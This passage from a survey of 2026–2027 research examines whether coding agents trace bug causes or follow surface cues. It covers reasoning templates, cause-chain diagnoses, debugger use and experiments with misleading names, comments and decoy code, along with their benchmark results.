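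Missing hints can't explain all of that difference, because the hardest bugs depend on timing and on interactions between processes. With the same kind of report, the models succeeded in 67.9% of cases on 14 bugs that could be traced within a single process. They could evidently fix many bugs from a description of the symptoms, at least when the chain from cause to effect was short.

Yan and colleagues also gave the agents extra evidence, such as logs, records of the program's state and notes on relevant code. The average on the hardest bugs rose from 31.0% to 50.0%, but the evidence sometimes misled the agent. One bug in Kvrocks, a database, made disk use grow past a test's threshold of 512 MB. Claude Opus 4.6 connected that figure with the default size limit of one of the database's logs, also 512 MB, and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code. The actual fault was in the code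 that copies data to other machines, where a thread was stuck waiting to send data over the network.

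## The view that agents must be made to show the causal link

On the fourth view, developers should require an agent to show each step from cause to effect before it concludes anything, and should give it tools that supply evidence for each step. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, should not have been allowed to pursue the wrong part of the Kvrocks code because a number matched. Telling an agent to be careful isn't enough, since Favia's instructions already asked for the root cause and warned against superficial associations. Researchers have tried forms that the model must fill in, diagnoses computed from real runs of the program, and a rule that rejects conclusions reached without running any code.

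### A form for the argument

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested a method they call semi-formal reasoning. The prompt contains a template, and the agent has to complete every field before it answers. Their main task was to compare two patches, or proposed code changes, for the same bug and decide whether the project's tests would give the same results with both. For this task, the template demands:

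1. **Premises:** what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. **Traced paths:** for each test, a claim that it will pass or fail with each patch, and the steps through the code that lead to that result.
3. **A counterexample:** a test that gives different results, or an argument that no such test exists.
4. **A conclusion** that follows from the claims and the definition of equivalence.

The agent could search and read the repository and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but it could not run the project's code. For comparison, the same agent was also given a short prompt that did not prescribe how to reason.

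One pair of patches came from Django, where two-digit years were wrong for dates before the year 1000. The first patch used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the second used `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Python's built-in `format` function would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". The second patch takes the remainder after dividing by 100, which is also 76. The agent, reasoning freely, concluded that the patches were equivalent.

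The template required the agent to trace the call to `format`, so the agent searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format` function at line 340. Python looks for a name in the current file before the built-in functions, so the first patch calls Django's version, which takes a date. When given the number 476, that function tries to read the day and raises an error because there is none. The test therefore fails with the first patch and passes with the second. The free-form answer had also set out its steps, with correct arithmetic, but one step relied on the name of a function that the agent had not read.

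### Gains and extra steps

The template helped more with comparing patches than with finding bugs. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, and the agent had to name every faulty place in its first five answers:

| Task | Model | Free-form | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| 200 patches compared with the developers' fix | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
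| 200 patches compared with the developers' fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| 90 Java bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| 90 Java bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |

With the template, Opus found four more of the Java bugs and Sonnet found one fewer. Even on the difficult patches, most of the improvement came from recognising equivalent patches, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On patches that differed, as in the Django case, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%.

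In one of the Java bugs, as in the example of the wrong date, the failure appeared in one place and came from another. A method in Mockito, a testing library, called itself endlessly until the program crashed. The free-form agent named that method as the fault. With the template, the agent traced the crash to an earlier method, which had overwritten a safe entry in a table with one that pointed to itself.

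On the difficult patches, the agent took an average of 28 steps with the template and 10 without it. On the other 200 patches, it took about twice as many steps with the template as without it. The gain might come from this extra work, although exploring more without the template did not raise the score on the 200 patches. Opus scored 87.5% in a single call that included the changed files, and 87.0% after about 20 steps of free exploration. Ugare and Chandra also tested the template on a small set of Java bugs, giving the model all the relevant code at once and no way to explore. The model located 63.9% of the bugs with the template and 55.6% without it, a difference of about three bugs. Reading more files can't explain that gain, but writing a longer argument might. Testing this would require letting the free-form agent use as many tokens as the agent with the template.

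### From correlated lines to causes

The links in the template come from the model's reading of the code, while an older line of research takes them from runs of the program. Zeller's delta debugging automates the intervention test. It removes part of an input that makes the program fail and runs the program again. If the program still fails, it continues with the smaller input, stopping when removing any remaining part would make the failure disappear. The same method also works on the values inside a running program, copying some of them from a passing run into a failing one. This can yield a chain of tested causes from the input to the failure, but it takes many experiments on the program's state.

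Statistical fault localization avoids these experiments. It records which lines each test runs and ranks the lines by how closely running them goes with failing. One measure of this is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(tp × tn − fp × fn) / √((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn))

Here tp is the number of failing tests that run the line, fp the number of passing tests that run it, fn the number of failing tests that don't, and tn the number of passing tests that don't.

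A line can score highly without causing the failure. Suppose a developer tests the date example with exports at 08:00, 09:00 and 10:00 in Tokyo, which get the wrong date, and at 19:00, 20:00 and 21:00, which get the right one. The morning tests happen to export PDF files and the evening tests spreadsheets. A line in the PDF code runs in all three failing tests and no passing ones, so it scores (3 × 3 − 0) / √81 = 1, the maximum, even though deleting the PDF code would not correct the date. The line in `clock.py` with the wrong sign runs in all six tests, so it counts as uncorrelated with the failure.

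Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, rank code by intervention instead. Their tool, SoftRex, is a search algorithm rather than a language-model agent. It changes pieces of the program and reruns the tests. In the theory behind it, a piece of code has a responsibility of 1/(1 + k) for the failure, where k is the smallest number of other pieces that must change along with it before the outcome changes. If two defects would each produce the failure on their own, each has a responsibility of 1/2, whereas changing one piece at a time would miss both. Trying every combination would take too long, so SoftRex estimates responsibility from a sample of changes. On Java bugs, it ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than existing tools that applied statistical formulas to the same changes.

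### How FORECAST builds a cause chain

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, combine the cheapness of the statistical methods with the form of Zeller's chains. Zeller is one of the researchers. Their system, FORECAST, needs a test that fails because of the bug and some tests that pass. It works as follows:

1. It inserts code that reports each call, branch, condition and comparison, and where the program sets and uses each variable.
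2. It runs the failing tests, then passing tests that share code with them.
3. It merges all the runs into one tree of calls, so that it can compare failing and passing runs in the same function, reached by the same route.
4. At each such point, it selects the fact that best separates failing from passing runs, using the coefficient above. It also records calls that only failing runs make.
5. It normally drops facts that score below 0.6, keeps at most ten and lists them in the order in which they occur.

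FORECAST adds this list to the bug report, and the agent then works as usual. No language model takes part in the diagnosis.

Smytzek and colleagues demonstrate it on a small calculator whose subtraction method, `Sub.evaluate()`, adds by mistake. One of the failing tests is `2 * (1 - 1)`. The resulting chain has four entries:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| The parser reads a symbol that is not a plus sign | 0.61 |
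| The parsing function returns a result | 0.61 |
| The multiplication calls `Sub.evaluate()`, which it does in no passing test | 0.66 |
| The multiplication reads its left operand at a particular line | 1.00 |

The third entry leads to the faulty method. The fourth has a perfect score but is unrelated to the bug. It appears because the left operand is a plain number in the failing test and a sum in the passing test used for comparison. The faulty line is missing because the passing test `1 - 0` also runs it and gets the right answer by luck.

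Smytzek and colleagues state that FORECAST does not prove that one entry causes the next, or that removing one would prevent the failure. Their "cause chain" is an ordered list of differences between runs, some of which may be coincidental. The strongest entry had a perfect score in 91% of their chains, but there was usually only one failing test, which makes a perfect score easy to achieve.

### Five repair agents on 300 issues

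They tested the diagnosis on all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite with five agents and two small models, neither of which used extended reasoning. The share of issues that each agent fixed rose in every case:

| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5, without | With chain | Qwen3.5 27B, without | With chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 71.3% | 23.0% | 54.3% |
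| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% | 89.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| All five | 48.5% | 70.9% | 31.2% | 56.1% |

Computing a diagnosis took a median of 40 minutes of machine time, and almost 11 hours for the slowest issue. With the diagnosis, the agents used the model less. With Haiku, the model cost per fixed issue fell from $0.85 to $0.49, not counting the machine time for computing the diagnosis.

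These gains come with a serious complication. FORECAST computed the chains from the developers' own tests, the same ones that decide whether an issue counts as fixed. Three of the agents never see those tests, so the chain told them something about how their work would be judged. RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover could run the tests with or without a chain, and both still improved, RepairAgent more than any other agent. To find out what in the chain was useful, Smytzek and colleagues replaced it with other information and counted how many of the 300 issues two of the agents fixed with Qwen3.5:

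| Added to the bug report | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| The issue's cause chain | 198 | 173 |
| The chain of another issue in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| The same causes in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations of the causes | 125 | 66 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | – |
| The ten methods ranked highest by statistical fault localization | 126 | – |
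| The cause chain and the test output | 234 | – |

The chain from the other issue was about as long and looked just as convincing, but it didn't help, so the benefit came from the content rather than the extra text. More computation can't explain the benefit either, because with Haiku the agents used about 40% fewer tokens per run on average, although Agentless used nearly twice as many. Test output closed 40% of the gap for mini-SWE-agent, and a statistical ranking closed only 10%.

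It is less clear that the chains helped by identifying causes. Only 55% of them named a file that the developers changed, and 12% named a line in the fix. With Haiku, the success rate rose by 23.7 percentage points on issues where the chain named a changed file and by 20.7 points on the others. Smytzek and colleagues think the agents benefited from seeing which code the failing test used and how its run differed from the passing ones. FORECAST also requires nothing of the agent, which can ignore the chain. The experiment is strong evidence for giving agents facts from real runs, but it didn't test whether agents do better when they have to justify their conclusions.

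### Agents that write and debug their own tests

Many bug reports arrive without a failing test, so FORECAST can't be used until someone writes one. An agent can write the test itself, but the test may mislead it. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three specialised test generators in place of an agent's usual way of reproducing bugs. The original agent fixed 74 of 100 issues, and the versions with generators fixed 71, 71 and 73. In one case, Django's admin pages displayed Chinese characters as codes, both in editable forms and on read-only pages. The generated test covered only the forms, and the agent stopped once that test passed, leaving the read-only pages unfixed.

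SWE-Doctor, the agent they then built, uses tests to investigate the bug rather than as targets to pass. It splits the bug report into separate requirements and writes a failing test for each. A debugging agent runs each test in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program to let its user inspect values, and works backwards from the failure to a suspected cause. If the agent tries to conclude before collecting any evidence from a run, the surrounding program rejects the conclusion and sends the agent back. This is stricter than a prompt template, which the model can fill in without doing the work. But the rule only checks that the agent has observed the program running, so the agent could still draw the wrong conclusion from what it saw.

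Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor did better than mini-SWE-agent, at a higher cost:

| Benchmark | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 436 bugs | 73.7%, $0.23 per issue | 75.7%, $0.43 per issue |
| SWE-bench Pro, 107 harder bugs | 50.5%, $0.52 per issue | 59.4%, $0.64 per issue |

On 50 of the harder bugs, SWE-Doctor with GPT-5.4 mini fixed 56%. When Guo and colleagues removed the debugging stage and gave the agent the tests directly, it fixed 48%, or four fewer bugs. The difference came from bugs for which the generated test was wrong, meaning it would fail even after a correct fix. Debugging raised the success rate on those bugs from 40.6% to 53.1%, and made no difference on bugs with a valid test. An agent can evidently learn something from a failing run even if the test checks for the wrong result. But removing the stage also removed the computation it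 used, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the evidence from that of the extra computation.

Agents can also test hypotheses just by reading code. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) describes CogniGent, a system in which one agent proposes a possible root cause for each candidate method. Other agents follow the calls from that method, abandon routes that look less likely and judge how well the code supports the hypothesis.

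One example is a bug in the database HBase, which kept a safety copy of a table after successfully using it to restore the table. The method `restoreSnapshot` contains a command to delete the copy, but it reports an error even after a successful recovery, so the program leaves the method before reaching that command. A keyword search ranked this method 87th, and CogniGent ranked it first.

Across 591 bug reports, CogniGent's mean average precision in locating faulty methods was 0.226, compared with 0.163 for keyword search. Without the agents that follow calls, its score fell to 0.183, so most of the advantage depended on that step. Each report took three minutes to process and cost about a quarter of a cent. CogniGent ranked a faulty method first for only 23% of the reports, but it used small models that are now well out of date.

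### Plausible chains that are false

A model can fill in a template with a chain of reasoning that looks sound but is wrong. Ugare and Chandra describe an agent that had to decide whether a program needed to check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a real situation where the directory could be missing, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had overlooked code further along that already handled a missing directory. Every step it cited was real, so a reader who checked the cited lines would have found nothing wrong.

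The template did not reliably stop the agent from guessing, either. In some of the remaining errors on patches, the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. In others, it could not see an outside library's source code, so it inferred a function's behaviour from its name. Automatic checks could catch some false links. Ugare and Chandra mention earlier work that translates a model's claims about code into Datalog, the language LogicLoc uses, and checks them against the program. A completed template is also easier for a person to check than a full trajectory.

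Running the code can expose a false link, but a general requirement to do so may be wasteful. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, put single-line faults into short Python programs, usually about 13 lines long, and rewrote the programs in several ways that kept their behaviour the same. Each agent received an exact description of what the program should do. By reading alone, agents running three recent models found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults in the rewritten programs. Instructions to gather evidence with a debugger and test runs had the following effect:

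| Model | Reading only | Told to gather evidence | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 (OpenAI) | 96.7% | 98.8% | 27 times |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.9% | 99.2% | 15 times |
| Sol 6.1 (OpenAI) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18 times |

When the tools were optional, Luna reached 98.2% and Qwen 99.1%. Both models rarely opened the debugger, and Luna used no tools in 88% of its runs. Earlier agents often handled debuggers badly. Daxerer and colleagues cite a system whose repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7% when the model had to operate the debugger directly.

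Real repositories are far larger than these programs, and their bug reports are less exact, so an agent working on them has more to gain from running the code. The models' few mistakes on the short programs are still informative. Some of the rewrites turned ordinary conditions into odd-looking double negations without changing their meaning. In about 70% of the new errors that Luna and Qwen made on those programs, the model blamed one of these conditions, although the conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Telling the agents to gather evidence by running the code removed 65% to 79% of the errors on those programs.

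## Whether models follow names or behaviour when the two conflict

The double negations that misled Luna and Qwen changed how a program looked but not what it did. Researchers have tested names in a similar way, by giving functions misleading ones. A function called `average` normally computes an average, so a model can answer a question about it correctly from either the name or the code. When the name is misleading, the two lead to different answers. Misleading names often change the answers of models that read short pieces of code, but most of the large effects appear in models released in 2024 or earlier, and step-by-step reasoning usually reduces them. There is much less evidence about agents working in whole repositories.

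### How the experiment works

A researcher changes every use of a name along with its definition, so the program behaves exactly as before. Here is an invented function with informative, neutral and misleading names:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)

def func0(var0):
    var1 = sum(var0)
    return var1 / len(var0)

def maximum(numbers):
    largest = sum(numbers)
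    return largest / len(numbers)
```

For the list 2, 4, 9, all three versions return 5. A model that follows the code answers 5 each time, while a model that follows the names answers 9 for the third version.

The neutral version shows how much a model's performance drops when a useful clue is missing. If performance drops further with `maximum`, the false meaning has probably misled the model. The clearest evidence of this is a wrong answer that fits the false name, such as 9.

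Researchers usually don't change names defined outside the code, such as Python's `sum` and `len`. These names are also clues, and they can help a model answer correctly even when the other names are misleading.

### Names borrowed from another function

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) took their misleading names from another, randomly chosen function so that they could check whether a model's answers moved towards what that function does. The table shows three of their tasks. In the first, the model classified a description as matching or not matching a function. In the second, it chose between the correct description and a description of the function that supplied the misleading names. In the third, it was given the start of a function and wrote the rest, which the researchers tested.

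| Task | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one description | GPT-4o mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| Choose between two | GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Complete the function | GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
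| | Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |

The second task gives the strongest evidence. Replacing the original names with placeholders made almost no difference, so the models did not need those names to pick the right description. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 points, and in every one of those errors the models chose the description that matched the false names. They still chose correctly about three times out of four, so they usually followed the code's behaviour when the names contradicted it.

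In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo followed misleading names rather than the code's behaviour. The function began by computing the mean of a list, as a first step towards the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean). With placeholder names, the model completed the function correctly. When Shen and colleagues named the function `even_odd_count` and the mean `even_count`, it wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference.

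The models may have got some answers right by using names that the researchers had left in place. In a further test, the researchers moved the names of outside functions and variables away from the lines that used them. Accuracy on the first task fell by another two to four points for the three models in the table, after allowing for the extra code this required.

Names mattered much less when nearby code made the answer plain. Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable, such as whether it held a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding code settled the question. Changing the variable's name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This may be partly because only one variable was renamed, whereas the other tasks involved renaming every eligible identifier. The cases were also fairly easy, since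 inferring a type from a line such as `x = 3` takes little tracing.

### Prompting and training against misleading names

Shen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect on one-sentence summaries. In some prompts, they included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. In others, they warned the model that names might have changed and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several models wrote better summaries of misleadingly named code with these prompts, but none did as well as with the original names.

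For smaller models, the researchers changed the training data instead. The scores below are for CodeT5, an older code model, and measure from 0 to 100 how much of a human-written summary's wording the model reproduced.

| Names in the training code | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Half of each | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

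Training on placeholders cut the gap between original and misleading names from 11 points to 6, but made summaries of ordinary code slightly worse. Training on the mixture avoided that decline and helped just as much when names were missing, but helped little when they were misleading. A model can evidently learn to manage without names and still rely on them when they are present. The researchers did not train any model on misleading names, which would have been closer to McCoy and colleagues' fix for BERT.

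However, summary scores are a poor measure of whether a model understood the code. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the words and symbols in each function, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell only from 18.8 to 15.0, about the same as with placeholders. A model can apparently get most of the score by identifying the topic.

### False comments and hints

Predicting a program's output is a stricter test because there is only one right answer. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models short programs with inputs and added text that contradicted the code. Some programs had false comments about what individual lines did. For others, GPT-4o wrote a false but plausible-sounding hint about the output.

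When the models answered immediately, false comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 points, and false hints lowered it by 11.1. When the models worked through the program in writing, the loss from hints fell from 20% of their original accuracy to 6%, and the loss from comments fell from 24% to 15%.

Telling the models to ignore comments made little difference when they answered immediately. On one of the two sets of programs, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 45.7% to 45.9%, compared with 64.5% without comments. The instruction helped more when the models wrote out their reasoning, raising DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, compared with 92.1% without comments.

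Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows their accuracy and average reasoning length in tokens on the same set of programs, including o3-mini at two levels of effort:

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, false hint | Tokens, no hint | Tokens, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
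| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B nearly always answered correctly despite the hints, but their reasoning was much longer. o3-mini lost more accuracy when it used more reasoning effort. The accuracy figures do not show whether o3-mini's wrong answers matched the hints.

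In one run, QwQ-32B computed the correct output, then reached the false hint and expressed doubt about its result. It ran through the program several more times, began listing possible explanations, and finally repeated "Hmm" for more than 12,000 tokens. It neither adopted the hint nor rejected it. Runs of this length occurred in only 4 of 479 tasks.

In real work, a contradiction between a comment and the code can be evidence of a bug. If a comment says that a function adds the timezone offset but the code subtracts it, the comment may be right and the code wrong. An agent looking for a bug therefore should not ignore names and comments altogether, but it has to distinguish what the code is supposed to do from what it does.

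### Describing a program and predicting its output

Names should matter more for some tasks than for others. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared two tasks, summarising a program and predicting its output. It tested summarising on both classes with long, descriptive names and programming-contest solutions, where most names are only a letter or two.

GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100. When the researchers removed the informative names, its average grade for its own summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and its average grade for DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. Grades for the two models' summaries of contest solutions fell by only three to five points. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line, which was accurate but missed the program's purpose. The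 lower grades are therefore better evidence that names carry information than that the model misread the code.

For output prediction, the models had to reason step by step. The researchers tried several kinds of names, including strings of characters that are hard to tell apart. On 96 contest solutions, the models were right on their first attempt this often:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Misleading |
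|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Misleading names hurt performance less than look-alike strings for all four models. If the models had mainly been following the meaning of the names, misleading names should have hurt most. The models seem to have had more trouble keeping track of which variable is which. Results were mixed on 37 more complex classes, where misleading names lowered scores by 0.3 to 8.9 points, but each class in that set counts for 2.7 points.

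Le and colleagues suspect that familiar names also help models recall answers from training. They changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output for nine contest solutions with their original names, five when the names were replaced with look-alike strings, and three when they were replaced with misleading names. These counts are small but consistent with the suspicion.

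### Recognising algorithms without names

The best evidence that models can use structure comes from a task that strongly encourages matching words. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked models whether methods from real Java projects implemented one of seven algorithms, such as bubble sort or binary search. They then gave the identifiers random names and asked again.

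Without the names, the models still recognised most of the implementations. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.90 to 0.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B. Precision improved for all three models, and Mixtral's improved the most, from 0.59 to 0.76. As a result, every model had a higher F1 score than it had with the names.

Neumüller and colleagues suggest that, with random names, a method could no longer be mistaken for bubble sort just because it was called `sort`. If so, the experiment is evidence that models use both code and names. They could recognise an algorithm from its code, but they accepted more look-alikes when the original names were available, much as Favia's agent did with commits. Bubble sort is also easier to recognise by structure than a project's own date-handling code, because it has a standard form that models have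 seen many times. In addition, the random names had no false meaning that the models needed to disregard.

### Whether people do any better

Names can mislead people as well. Shen and colleagues cite older research in which misleading cues gave programmers a false first impression of a program. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small language models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the outputs of the same 20 short functions, with these success rates:

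| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Students, intermediate | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Students, most experienced | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |

The two best of the seven models tested lost 10 to 12 points when the names changed from uninformative to misleading, compared with less than one point for the students as a whole. The researchers think that the most experienced students did better with misleading names because they relied on the code's structure, but the difference could easily be chance. These students gave 17 right answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones. The falls in beginners' and intermediates' scores are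 no more certain.

So the comparison does not establish that people resist false names better than models do, and it provides little evidence about professional programmers. It also used models with at most seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than those developers use as agents.

### A newer model that describes the code correctly and keeps the wrong name

A model can output a wrong name even when it has read the code correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program that arranges a graph on screen by making its points repel one another. In the altered version, the repulsion strength was named `attraction`. When the code was readable, the model corrected such names.

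Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the program, scrambling its order and encoding its text, and asked the model to restore it. The model kept false names in all eight runs with the basic request. In 15 of 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, it also described the operation correctly, for example with the comment "Repulsion force strength" beside the variable `attraction`. Asking it to check each name against the mathematics, or warning that the names might be deliberately false, made no difference. When asked for a fresh implementation instead, the model kept false names in one run in five.

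Keeping the names may have been a reasonable reading of the first request, since restoring a program normally includes restoring its names. The study covers two programs, and one person designed the tests and judged the comments. It still shows why the question put to a model matters, because most of these runs would have passed a test of code understanding based only on the comments, although all of them would have failed one based only on the variable names.

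### Agents in renamed repositories

An agent can check a doubtful name by opening the function or running it. In Chen and colleagues' fully disguised repositories, the agents used more than 80% of their extra steps to find and examine code rather than to edit or test it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often ran small pieces of code to see what they did, while GPT-5.4 mini mostly searched and read.

On questions about repositories, replacing the names lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100. DeepSeek's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.5, though it took 41% more steps. Running code may explain this difference, but two models are too few to show that it does. These agents also never had to choose between a matching name and the real cause, because the names were replaced in the bug reports too.

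Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, came closer to making models choose between names and behaviour. They rewrote repositories in 14 ways that preserved behaviour. Two of these added decoy code that had no effect but contained method names or phrases from the bug report, so that a search for those words would find it. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs on 54 issues. Each agent attempted each issue 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

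The share of issues fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The largest fall was for Opus on SWE-bench Pro, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the report and the decoys misled it. In another, an agent running MiniMax M2.5 noticed the strange code, found in the project's history that the latest commit had added it, and reverted that commit. Agents reverted the commit so often when there were many decoys that the researchers limited the number of decoys.

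These drops are smaller than most that Shen and colleagues measured on single functions, which is encouraging for agents, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Most versions in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment combined three kinds of change, often without any decoys, and the only renaming replaced local variables with synonyms. The researchers also scored agents by the issues they fixed, so an agent that followed a decoy but later recovered would count as a success.

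### An experiment that would separate names from causes

The snippet experiments show that false names and comments can change a model's answer even when the code alone determines the correct one. They do not measure how often an agent would blame the wrong function because of its name. Researchers could measure this by swapping the names of the faulty function and a harmless one in the same repository, without changing the bug report.

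In the example of the wrong date, researchers could rename the faulty function `now()` to `write_footer` and rename a harmless function that writes the page footer to `local_time`. A report about a wrong date and timezone would then match the harmless function's name. An agent that went by names would blame `local_time`, while one that followed the calls from the export function would reach the wrong sign inside `write_footer`. The reports would have to describe only symptoms, since an error message that quoted the old names would reveal the swap. The researchers would also have to hide the project's history and choose bugs newer than the model.

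Each agent would work on three versions of every repository: one with the original names, one with placeholders and one with swapped names. The placeholder version would show how often the agent blames the harmless function for reasons other than its name. If it did so in 5% of runs with placeholders and 30% with swapped names, the false names would account for 25 percentage points. Repeating the test with and without permission to run the code would show how much of that error an agent can correct by checking what the functions do.

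## Whether a correct answer shows that the cause was traced

When the function with the matching name is also the faulty one, an agent gives the same correct answer whether it relied on the name or traced the code. Several studies from 2026 therefore score the answer and the investigation separately. In three of them, between a tenth and a fifth of the correct results followed a poor or incomplete investigation. The three studies define such an investigation differently, and none establishes how many of these results were guesses.

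### Planting faults with a known cause

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) tested agents on data pipelines, which are series of programs that turn raw tables into the figures a company reports. They introduced one fault, such as a renamed column or missing values, into a working pipeline and ran the pipeline again to see what symptom it caused. A program maps the pipeline's tables, columns, logs and other objects, and the connections between them. Because the fault is known, the program can use this map to find the evidence path, which is the set of objects that connects the fault to the symptom. The agent is given only the symptom, but it can inspect tables, run queries, read logs and trace dependencies before it names the faulty object.

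The main measure of the investigation is evidence recall:

evidence recall = objects on the path that the agent inspected / all objects on the path

If the agent names the right object but its recall is below one half, Kwok and colleagues call this an unsupported correct answer, or a lucky guess.

In the paper's example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no test fails. The fault is in the table `stg_fx_rates`, which supplies the previous day's exchange rates. `stg_payments` uses those rates to convert payments to dollars, `fct_revenue` draws on `stg_payments`, and the dashboard draws on `fct_revenue`. The three tables form the evidence path. One agent inspects the rates and the payments, traces the dependencies and names `stg_fx_rates`, so its recall is 1. Another reads only the dashboard figure and a log, then names the same table. The paper gives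 this agent a recall of 1/3. The figure should be 0 by the paper's own list, since neither the dashboard nor the log is on the path, but the answer counts as unsupported either way.

An agent could get perfect recall by opening everything, so the study also reports precision, the share of inspected objects that are on the path. In a pilot, precision was about 0.47.

### Right answers without the evidence

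Seven models each attempted 64 tasks twice:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with support | Share of right answers without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
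| Average | 48% | 40% | 18% |

The unsupported answers all came from cases where the pipeline reported an error. The models gave 326 right answers in those cases, 75 of them without support. When a figure was wrong but the pipeline reported no error, as in the exchange-rate example, all 105 right answers had support, so the kind of guess that example illustrates never occurred in the main experiment.

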